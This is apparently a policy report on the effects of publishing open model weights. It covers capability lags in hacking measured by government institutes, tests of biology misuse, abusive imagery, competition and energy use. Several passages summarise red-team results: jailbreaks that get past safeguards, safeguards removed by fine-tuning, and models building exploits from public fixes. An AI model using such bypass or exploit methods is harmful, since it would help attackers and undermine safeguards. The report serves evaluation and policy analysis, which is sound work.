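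For energy, the baseline is the electricity people would have used if the developer had kept the weights private. Some would have used a hosted service, others an older open model, and others no AI at all. A proper comparison therefore needs to include the training that publication avoids or encourages, the energy per request and the number of requests. Measuring only energy per request would miss a rebound effect, in which cheaper use leads to more use. Cumulative energy use is easier to track than cumulative risk, because kilowatt-hours can be added together, unlike risks of different kinds. The harm is also easier to limit later, because users can switch off their machines even though the developer cannot recall the weights.

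Measuring local effects requires a baseline for each place, because publication may move inference from one company's data centre to several others, lowering demand in one town and raising it in another while the national total stays the same. An analyst would have to know where the computation would have happened otherwise, and few residents or officials can find that out. If a data centre would have been built anyway to run closed-weight models, its effect on power bills or water is not marginal in NTIA's sense. Residents still bear that effect, so officials should consider it when making decisions about the data centre, even if it is irrelevant to decisions about the weights.

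## What does the evidence show about misuse and safety benefits?

Governments have measured the capability lag most thoroughly for hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the leading open-weight models trail closed-weight ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* These figures measure performance in tests, and for most kinds of misuse there is much more evidence about what models can do than about harm that has occurred, except for sexual abuse imagery.

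### Cyberattack

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen suit a technically trained person with little security experience, and eight normally require a specialist with at least ten years' practice. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI then looked for closed-weight models with a similar success rate and counted the months between the release dates. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

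The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated company network that the model has to break into without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall partway because it can't carry out a long plan, rather than because it lacks hacking skill. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

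The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices could lead more people to attempt attacks.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes similar comparisons. It combines many tests into one score using a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with the frontier both in hacking and overall, and CAISI (2026) compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier on overall ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a hacking index from Epoch AI to the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI also tracks general capability. The Decoder reports an estimate by Lyptus Research from a study with 291 hacking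 tasks.

| Source | Open-weight models | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Hacking | 5.7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 on average |

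The estimates cover different models and tests, so differences of a month or two between them mean little. Together they suggest that after a hacking ability appears in a closed-weight model, defenders have roughly half a year before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

In April 2026 two closed-weight models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The July estimate could not show how soon open-weight models would follow. That month AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best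 closed-weight models had managed six and seven. The institutes also tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the program, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the flaws. CAISI had found in November 2025 that an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones.

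Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better, performing about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and restricts who can use it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small company network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be chance. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

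Neither model completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same while the level of hacking ability available to everyone has risen. K3.1 Pro was released four months after Mythos 5, and Moonshot published the weights about five months after Mythos 5.

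These comparisons measure what models can do but not whether the public can use those abilities. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the American models ran with some safeguards switched off, a form unavailable to the public. A criminal may therefore get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests. But when the tasks involved building an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) and stated no bad purpose, it refused none of the ten. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks in its test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the same test.

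CAISI also examined DeepSeek's models in 2025 and reported "shortcomings and risks" (CAISI, 2025). According to a Just Security article critical of Chinese models, CAISI asked one of DeepSeek's models to assist with hacking and internet fraud and never met a refusal, whereas similar American models nearly always refused.

The open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese and the closed-weight ones American, so the results don't separate the effect of publishing weights from the developers' other choices. For example, Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more requests. Some closed-weight models also have weak safeguards. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request.

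Tests on realistic targets show that open-weight models' cyberattack abilities extend beyond short exercises. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

Researchers at Epoch AI went further and attacked current versions of Firefox in an offline environment. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before users receive the update, so an attacker can work backwards from a fix to the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read a file on their computer.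 Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project cost more than $100,000. A similar amount spent on Chrome produced no working attack.

None of these tests harmed anyone, and most were easier than a real attack. AISI's ranges, for example, have no staff trying to stop the intruder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real operations comes largely from AI companies' own security analyses. Nobody has comparable records for copies of open-weight models on private machines, so the evidence doesn't show what share of attacks involves open weights. A lack of recorded cases would not mean that such attacks are rare.

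### Biological and chemical misuse

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI models now outperform PhD-level experts in these fields at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These findings concern AI as a whole, so they do not measure how much publishing weights adds to the risk.

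CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a confident but wrong protocol would count as a safeguard failure even if it helped nobody. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the biology tasks.

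OpenAI's 2025 testing of gpt-oss was more demanding than CAISI's testing of GLM-5.2, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to bring out its most dangerous abilities. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards in place and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Wallace and colleagues found a small gain in biology over the open-weight models of mid-2025. That result is weak evidence about a release in late 2026, when both the new model and the alternatives are much stronger.

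There is less evidence on chemical weapons. AISI describes chemistry and biology capabilities together, and CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards covered only hacking and biology. The measured lag in hacking cannot substitute for evidence on chemistry, because AISI warns against using it to draw conclusions about other abilities.

None of these tests shows that anyone has made a biological or chemical weapon using an open-weight model. They also don't measure how much easier a model would make it for a particular person, who would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. NTIA's hypothetical weapon case depended on those obstacles. But one successful attack could kill many people, so governments have reason to act on evidence of capability before any harm is documented.

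### Sexual abuse imagery

Sexual abuse imagery is a misuse that has already caused harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic sexual images of children, citing the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. Non-consensual intimate images of adults are also well documented, although Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

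NTIA's finding of added risk makes sense under its own test. A company that hosts a closed-weight image model can check each picture before the user receives it, but no company can do this when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Ordinary photo-editing software can also produce fake images, but each one takes more skill and far more time, so one person can make many more with an image model.

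Models that make convincing pictures can be small because the task takes much less general ability than planning a cyberattack. A size threshold chosen for national security, like the one in the executive order, therefore misses them.

However, the case for restricting a new image model is weaker than the evidence of harm might suggest, because older models would stay in circulation. Blocking the release would help only to the extent that the new model made images more realistic, easier to produce or available in a new form such as video. To measure that effect, investigators would have to count abusive images and find out which model made them, including whether it was an altered open-weight model or a closed service whose controls had failed.

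### What developers can do before release

People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so developers have looked for protections that are harder to undo. The most direct is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because a model that never learned a subject should be harder to misuse than one that learned it and was then trained to refuse.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data has had mixed results so far. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes several studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. In one, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when it removes an entire field of technical knowledge. It has worked less well on narrow scientific topics and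 on general tendencies such as producing abusive language. The method OpenAI tried on gpt-oss was ineffective, which suggests that the details of the filtering matter a great deal. Developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used, so outsiders struggle to tell why one attempt succeeded and another failed.

Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Removing everything about software flaws would also make a model worse at finding and repairing them. Moonshot cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights, but AISI found the model about as capable as Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges. Measuring the effect of the cut would require comparing K3.1 Pro with an otherwise identical model trained on the full data.

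Filtering training data is also difficult in practice, because the data comes in many languages and the same passage can be harmful in one context and useful in another. A developer may discover only after a long training run that a filter failed, and may then have to retrain the model from the beginning. It is unclear whether a model could work out a dangerous procedure from the harmless material the filter lets through.

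Researchers are also trying to build models whose safeguards resist fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that these methods can at best make tampering harder, because enough further training can undo any safeguard. The extra work may still discourage people with little money or skill, but it offers less protection against a well-funded group.

A developer can also delay publication for testing. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even so, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in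 place. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the Firefox study supports their finding. In that study, Ament and colleagues met no refusals from Z.ai or any other company that hosted the model for them.

Developers can also publish separate filters. Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight model, checks text and images against rules that its operator writes. A school or business could use such a filter to protect its users, but someone who wants harmful output can leave it out.

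### Outside audits, safety research and defence

Published weights can also make AI safer by letting outsiders examine a model without relying on its developer. For example, CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running the model on its own servers, and it reproduced Z.ai's results on two tests. Z.ai had also placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test of its own design.

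Hosted access might have been enough to expose that discrepancy. CAISI also tests closed-weight models, but to measure their full abilities it used versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. An auditor with the weights knows exactly which version it is testing, can repeat the test after the developer has replaced that version, and can fine-tune the model to find out what a malicious user could do with it. Tse and colleagues argue that a larger pool of evaluators will find more bugs, biases and false claims. This is plausible, but they do not measure how many more.

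Some research is impossible through a hosted service. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model produces its answers, often need to examine its weights and internal calculations. AISI says its Model Transparency team's research depends on such access, and the publication of DeepSeek R1 let independent safety researchers study a model close to the frontier. These examples show that published weights make some studies possible, but not how much safer AI has become as a result or whether giving the weights to selected researchers would have achieved the same.

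Open-weight models can help defenders keep data private. For example, a hospital investigating a computer break-in can analyse its records with a model on its own machines. It can also adapt the model to its own systems and keep working if a supplier changes or withdraws a service. Both AISI and Tse et al. describe such advantages, but neither measures how many attacks these advantages prevent.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week but a hospital cannot change its defences that fast (The Next Web). The Firefox study also helped defenders, because the researchers reported a previously unknown flaw and Mozilla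 fixed it on 27 October. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

The largest measured benefit to defenders came from a closed-weight model. Anthropic gave trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Those organisations could begin repairs before attackers had a model of similar ability. The programme did not need published weights, so it is a demanding baseline for claims that open release helps defenders. Open weights add the most benefit for defenders who are outside such programmes or whose data must stay on their own machines.

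## Does publishing weights make AI markets more competitive?

Published weights make it cheaper to build products on AI models and to sell access to those models. They are much less help to a company that wants to train its own frontier model. A government therefore has to assess competition separately in three markets: training frontier models, hosting models and building products on them.

### Training, hosting and building products

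Companies that build products such as coding assistants or customer-service tools gain most clearly from published weights. Training a leading language model takes thousands of powerful chips running for weeks or months, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). A start-up that downloads the weights avoids that cost and pays only to adapt and run the model.

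Published weights also make it easier to switch hosts. Customers can buy a closed-weight model only from its developer or the developer's cloud partners. If the price rises or the model is withdrawn, they have to move to a different model, rewrite their instructions and repeat their tests. Users of an open-weight model can take the same model to another host. Changing to a different model, open or closed, still takes work because staff have to learn its strengths and weaknesses.

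Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model and sell access to it, unless the licence forbids it. Hosts selling the same model compete on price and speed, which pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. But the largest cloud companies own much of the hardware and run the marketplaces where businesses find models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell open-weight models alongside closed ones. In *AI Foundation Models* (2024), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) noted that such marketplaces could in time give their owners control over distribution.

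Frontier training is harder to enter because a copy of someone else's weights does not supply chips, data or staff. NTIA therefore expected publication to change little there. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. Publication may even make training harder to finance, since a developer recovers little of its spending when many hosts sell its model at cost. However, at least nine Chinese developers now train large open-weight models with similar scores. They may have learned from one another's releases, but they also had their own money and chips, so their success does not show how much publication helped.

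### What competition authorities have found

The CMA called open models "an important force for competition and innovation" after two reviews of the sector. Its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) cites a Stanford count of 52 open models and 21 closed or limited ones released between September 2023 and March 2024. Such a count is a poor measure of market power because it gives an unused model the same weight as GPT-4.

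The CMA worried most about a few large technology companies that control both what developers need and how customers reach AI. They could withhold chips, data or expertise from rivals, steer customers towards their own models through phones, search engines and office software, or use partnerships to extend their power. The CMA found more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. Published weights help a company that cannot get a good model, but they do not provide chips or stop the owner of an operating system from installing its own assistant on every device.

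In 2024, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told start-up founders that open weights could lower costs and barriers to entry. In the same speech, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator*, she stressed how much capital it takes to build a foundation model. Gail Slater, the Justice Department's antitrust chief under the next administration, also said that building on open models removes "a significant barrier to entry for startups", according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). Both officials were judging what open weights can do, and neither gave figures for how much they had changed prices or market shares.

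### Power and sites as barriers to entry

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published an opinion on generative AI in June 2024. On 17 December 2025, it published a study of AI's energy and environmental impact, *Les questions concurrentielles relatives à l’impact énergétique et environnemental de l’Intelligence Artificielle*. The study treats electricity and suitable land as possible barriers to entry, especially for smaller companies.

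The French industry estimates that electricity makes up 30 to 50 percent of a data centre's operating costs. A grid connection takes five to seven years on average. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which together hold about 58 percent of the world's capacity in very large data centres, can negotiate better terms with power suppliers than a small host can. Several companies told the authority they feared that the largest operators would reserve more power than they needed, keeping it from rivals.

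France has responded by requiring applicants to prove that they control the land, and by letting grid operators take back capacity that a customer does not use. It has also created an accelerated procedure that cuts the wait to three or four years for projects of 400 megawatts to 1 gigawatt. A small company would probably benefit from this only as a tenant of a larger one. The authority regards serious shortages as hypothetical in France so far. It contrasts this with Ireland, where data centres use more than 20 percent of the electricity and the country has had to limit new ones.

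These barriers affect open and closed models alike, but they limit how much publishing weights can increase competition. Training can take place far from cities, but inference often has to run near them so that answers arrive quickly. Companies that enter the market to host open-weight models therefore compete for capacity in some of the most crowded parts of the grid.

Customers can often run small models on equipment they already have. The Autorité de la concurrence expects demand for economical models to help smaller developers compete with larger ones. It adds that open models can be reused by others, who then benefit from the computing already used to train them.

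### Prices and market shares

In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 showed similar ability to Claude Opus 4.5, and a run with it cost little more than half as much. AISI is a government body that sells neither model.

Most other figures come from companies and organisations with an interest in the result. Vercel sells a gateway, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. It reports in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) that open-weight models processed 36 percent of the gateway's tokens in July 2026 but received 8.6 percent of spending. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives 56 and 14 percent for August. By October the token share had passed 70 percent, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

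The mix of models used on OpenRouter, a similar marketplace, has also changed rapidly. Nagle and Yue found that closed models accounted for on average 80 percent of its tokens and over 95 percent of its revenue. In June 2026 the venture capitalist Tunguz put open-weight models' share of its tokens at 69 percent. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, reported in July 2026 that open models accounted for about a third of real-world use and 4 percent of revenue.

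| Source | Period | Open-weight share of tokens or use | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, OpenRouter | Average, published November 2025 | About 20% | Under 5% |
| Tunguz, OpenRouter | June 2026 | 69% | Not given |
| Mozilla, several sources | Published July 2026 | About a third | 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vaughan-Nichols, on Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

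Based on the Vercel shares, a token from another model cost on average about six times as much as an open-weight token in July and nearly eight times as much in August. Much of that gap exists because customers send cheap, high-volume tasks to DeepSeek and harder ones to Anthropic, which received 65 percent of July's spending for 30 percent of the tokens. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which compete for the harder tasks, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models.

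*Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price per token on Vercel fell by 13.6 percent in July and by a further 23.2 percent in August. Vercel calculates that July's average would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models. July's fall therefore came almost entirely from customers moving to cheaper models, some of them closed, rather than from sellers cutting prices. Three-quarters of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix that month, so customers of a gateway can clearly switch models.

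Business Standard (2026) reports Mozilla's estimate that the price of performance like GPT-4's has fallen from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Mozilla credits much of the fall to Meta's Llama 3.1 and to DeepSeek. But better chips and more efficient methods also cut costs, and closed-weight developers compete with one another, so it is uncertain how much of the fall is due to published weights.

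Token shares also exaggerate how many customers have switched to open-weight models. Agents call a model many times to finish one task, so a few heavy users can move the total. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents sent 79 percent of the marketplace's tokens by November 2026, up from 19 percent in December 2025. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 29 percent of Vercel's tokens in June, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one. Neither marketplace's data cover models that people run on their own machines. In *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026), Lambert, who compiles much of the available data, calls all these measurements "incredibly imprecise".

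### How much could customers save?

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by using open models more. They looked on OpenRouter for cases where customers used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and did better on standard tests, then calculated what those customers would have paid if they had switched. The savings on OpenRouter came to between $104 million and $146 million. OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market, so they scaled the savings up to the whole market. Other ways of scaling give estimates of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

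The estimate depends on price and test scores capturing what customers want. Some customers may pay more for reliability, legal assurances or a supplier they trust, and switching would save them money but lose them those benefits. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this but cannot separate such reasons from habit or lack of information. They also leave out subscription chatbots and fine-tuned models. Because open models' share of OpenRouter has risen so much, the figure is a poor guide to the savings still available in late 2026.

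Nagle works at MIT and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The paper's opening acknowledgements list no sponsor, but Nagle (2025) discloses in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* that Meta commissioned a separate Linux Foundation review of the economic effects of open-source AI.

### Why a duty of openness can backfire

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how requiring developers to be fully open could leave people worse off. A government might consider such a requirement if open models save customers money.

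The economic model has four parties: an established AI developer (the incumbent), a company that builds a product on the incumbent's AI model (the deployer), a rival developer (the entrant) and the product's users. In the first period, only the incumbent's AI model exists. The incumbent chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, and the deployer decides how much effort to put into adapting the AI model. In the second period, the entrant offers its own AI model at the low fee, and the deployer either stays with the incumbent or switches.

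Openness, written η, makes adaptation cheaper, so that an effort of Q costs cQ²/(1+η), where c is a constant. But it also helps the entrant, because the deployer can reuse published tools and technical details when it adapts the entrant's model. The incumbent's model gets cheaper to keep adapting, at a rate k, as the deployer uses it more. The deployer stays with the incumbent if kQ is at least η, meaning that the deployer's experience with the incumbent's model is worth at least as much as the help that openness gives the entrant.

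When k is small, the incumbent charges the high fee, opens its model fully and lets the deployer leave. When k is larger, it keeps the high fee but limits openness so that the deployer stays. When k is larger still, it charges the low fee, which encourages so much use that the deployer stays even though the model is fairly open.

Requiring full openness disrupts this last strategy. The incumbent can no longer retain the deployer, so it has no reason to keep the first fee low. The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its sets of illustrative values, with k at 0.26 and full openness at 1.5.

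| | Without the duty | With the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's first-period fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Incumbent's first-period openness | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Adaptation effort, first period | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Adaptation effort, second period | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Total benefit to companies and users | 158.7 | 154.2 |

The duty makes the model slightly more open and the fee five times as high. The deployer does less in the first period and a little more in the second, and the total benefit falls by about 3 percent. Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap. With these values, the trap appears only when k lies between about 0.257 and 0.267. Below that range the duty does no harm, and it increases the total benefit where the incumbent would otherwise restrict openness and charge the high fee.

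The result assumes that the deployer's experience is useless with the entrant's model. If some of that experience carries over, or if openness helps the entrant less than assumed, the trap can disappear. The result also assumes that the two models are equally capable and that the entrant arrives whatever the incumbent does. If a duty instead brings in an entrant that would have stayed out, the duty can do more good than harm.

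For open weights, the most doubtful assumption is that the incumbent still sets the price after opening its model fully. Once weights are public under a permissive licence, other hosts can offer the same model for less, and an incumbent charging a fivefold fee would lose customers at once. The trap is more plausible under a licence like Kimi K3's, which requires large hosts to negotiate with the developer. It also applies when a developer releases documentation and tools for a model but remains its only host.

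The model also gives a reason to be careful with subsidies. If the government pays part of the deployer's fee, the incumbent may switch from the low fee to the high one and reduce openness. In some cases the deployer then pays more than it did before the subsidy.

### Entrenchment, changing terms and shared dependence

Developers may publish weights to strengthen their own position. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates from Hugging Face data that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers must therefore expect a return later. Alibaba, for example, gives away Qwen and sells hosting for it through its own cloud. Customers gain from the free model but could lose if rivals leave the market and the developer then raises its prices or withholds its next model.

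Developers can quickly change whether they publish weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, withheld those of Muse Spark in April 2026, and published those of the smaller Muse Glimmer in August. The FTC warned in 2024 about companies that use temporary openness to consolidate power. A licence such as Apache 2.0 protects users of the existing version, because the developer cannot revoke it, but the next version can carry stricter terms. That protection may be worth little if users move to new models quickly. On Vercel's gateway, models that had not been available there six months earlier processed 81 percent of July's tokens.

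A market can also have many products built on few underlying models. Qwen's many derivatives, for example, all build on one company's work. A leading model's share can shrink. DeepSeek's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from nearly 80 percent in early 2025 to 40 percent by the end of the year, according to Tunguz (2025). But on Vercel, DeepSeek processed about a quarter of all tokens in July 2026, or roughly 70 percent of the open-weight total. If a widely used model has a security flaw or a systematic error, competing companies' products built on it may all have the same problem.

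This dependence differs from reliance on a closed-weight supplier, which can raise the price or cut off access for everyone. Nobody can do that to copies of open weights already in circulation, but their users may still rely on one company, often in another country, for the next improvement. The CMA wants "fully independent, competing offerings between different model developers". To check for these, an authority would have to find out which model each product uses, because counting products or brands would overstate how much choice there is.

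## Does publishing weights raise or lower the use of energy, water and materials?

Publishing weights can save the electricity that other developers would have spent on training. It can also lead people to use AI more, or to run it on machines that sit idle for much of the day. Whether total energy use rises or falls depends on four quantities:

Total energy = (training runs × energy per run) + (requests × energy per request)

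Publication can change all of them.

| Quantity | How publication can lower it | How publication can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Developers adapt an existing model instead of training their own | People fine-tune models who would otherwise have trained nothing |
| Energy per run | Starting from existing weights takes less training | Developers train small models for longer so that others can run them cheaply |
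| Requests | No obvious way | Lower prices and private use attract more requests |
| Energy per request | Small adapted models replace large general ones | Scattered hosts leave hardware idle |

### How many requests cancel an avoided training run?

Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, measured the energy used to train and run OLMo, a family of open-weight models from the US-based Allen Institute for AI. Training OLMo 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, took 157 megawatt-hours (MWh). They also ran 2,400 chat prompts through the model on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Each prompt took about 0.0075 watt-hours (Wh) when all of them arrived at once, and 0.149 Wh, about twenty times as much, when they arrived one per second. Handling prompts together saves energy because the chip has to read the weights from memory to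 produce each token, and one read can serve many prompts.

Suppose that publishing a model like this one saves one other developer a 157 MWh training run, but also moves all requests from a single company, which would have served them in full batches, to scattered hosts. The number of requests that cancels the saving is 157 MWh divided by the extra energy each request uses on the scattered hosts.

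| Requests each scattered host receives | Energy per request | Extra compared with full batches | Requests that cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per second | 0.020 Wh | 0.013 Wh | 12.2 billion |
| 1 per second | 0.149 Wh | 0.142 Wh | 1.1 billion |

One host with one request per second would take 35 years to reach 1.1 billion. A thousand such hosts would take 13 days.

If publication saves ten training runs, the threshold is ten times as high. The answers in this test averaged about 200 tokens, and longer answers take much more energy. At 4,000 tokens per answer, the threshold for the slower hosts would fall to roughly 55 million requests. If every host filled its batches, the hosting would waste nothing, and it would take about 21 billion additional short requests to use up the saving.

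These measurements leave out the power a chip draws between requests. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) cites an estimate that an idle chip draws about 20 percent of its maximum, which would be 140 watts for an H100. At that rate, 128 idle H100s would use up the 157 MWh in a year.

### How much training does reuse avoid?

Publishing a model's weights prevents a training run only if someone would otherwise have trained a similar model, which is difficult to establish. Meta says in *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, the information page for one of its open-weight models, that because it releases the weights, others will not incur the training energy and emissions. Training Scout and the related model Maverick took 7.38 million chip-hours, or about 5.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh) at the chips' maximum power. But most people who download Llama could never have afforded to train a similar model. Without the weights,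 they would have paid for a hosted service, used another open model or done without.

Published weights seem to have replaced some training runs at larger developers. Many of the large American open models of 2026 are adaptations of Chinese ones, and some of the American developers might otherwise have trained their own. But the leading Chinese companies train their own large models even though they could start from one another's weights.

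When a developer does start from existing weights, the energy saving can be large. The team behind Apertus, the Swiss public model, made version 1.5 by continuing to train version 1.0. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) estimates that the main runs used about 1.1 GWh, compared with about 5 GWh for training version 1.0 from scratch. The 1.1 GWh figure excludes post-training, evaluation and smaller experiments. The computing time allocated over the whole project is equivalent to about 5 GWh, so the main runs account for only a small part of the energy used. The Apertus team was also reusing its own weights, which a developer can do without publishing them, and only reuse by others is an effect of publication.

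Adapting an existing model to one field can take much less energy than training a new one. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024) reports 65 MWh for all the training and debugging of two legal models. That is just over 1 percent of the Apertus 1.0 figure, although the models and measurement methods differ.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, covering Olmo 3, a later generation of the Allen Institute's models. The final training of the larger base model, with 32 billion parameters, used 1,515 MWh. Turning that base into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, used another 98 MWh. Someone who downloaded the base and repeated only this last stage would use about 6 percent of the energy needed for both stages. Turning the base into an ordinary chat model used less than 6 MWh.

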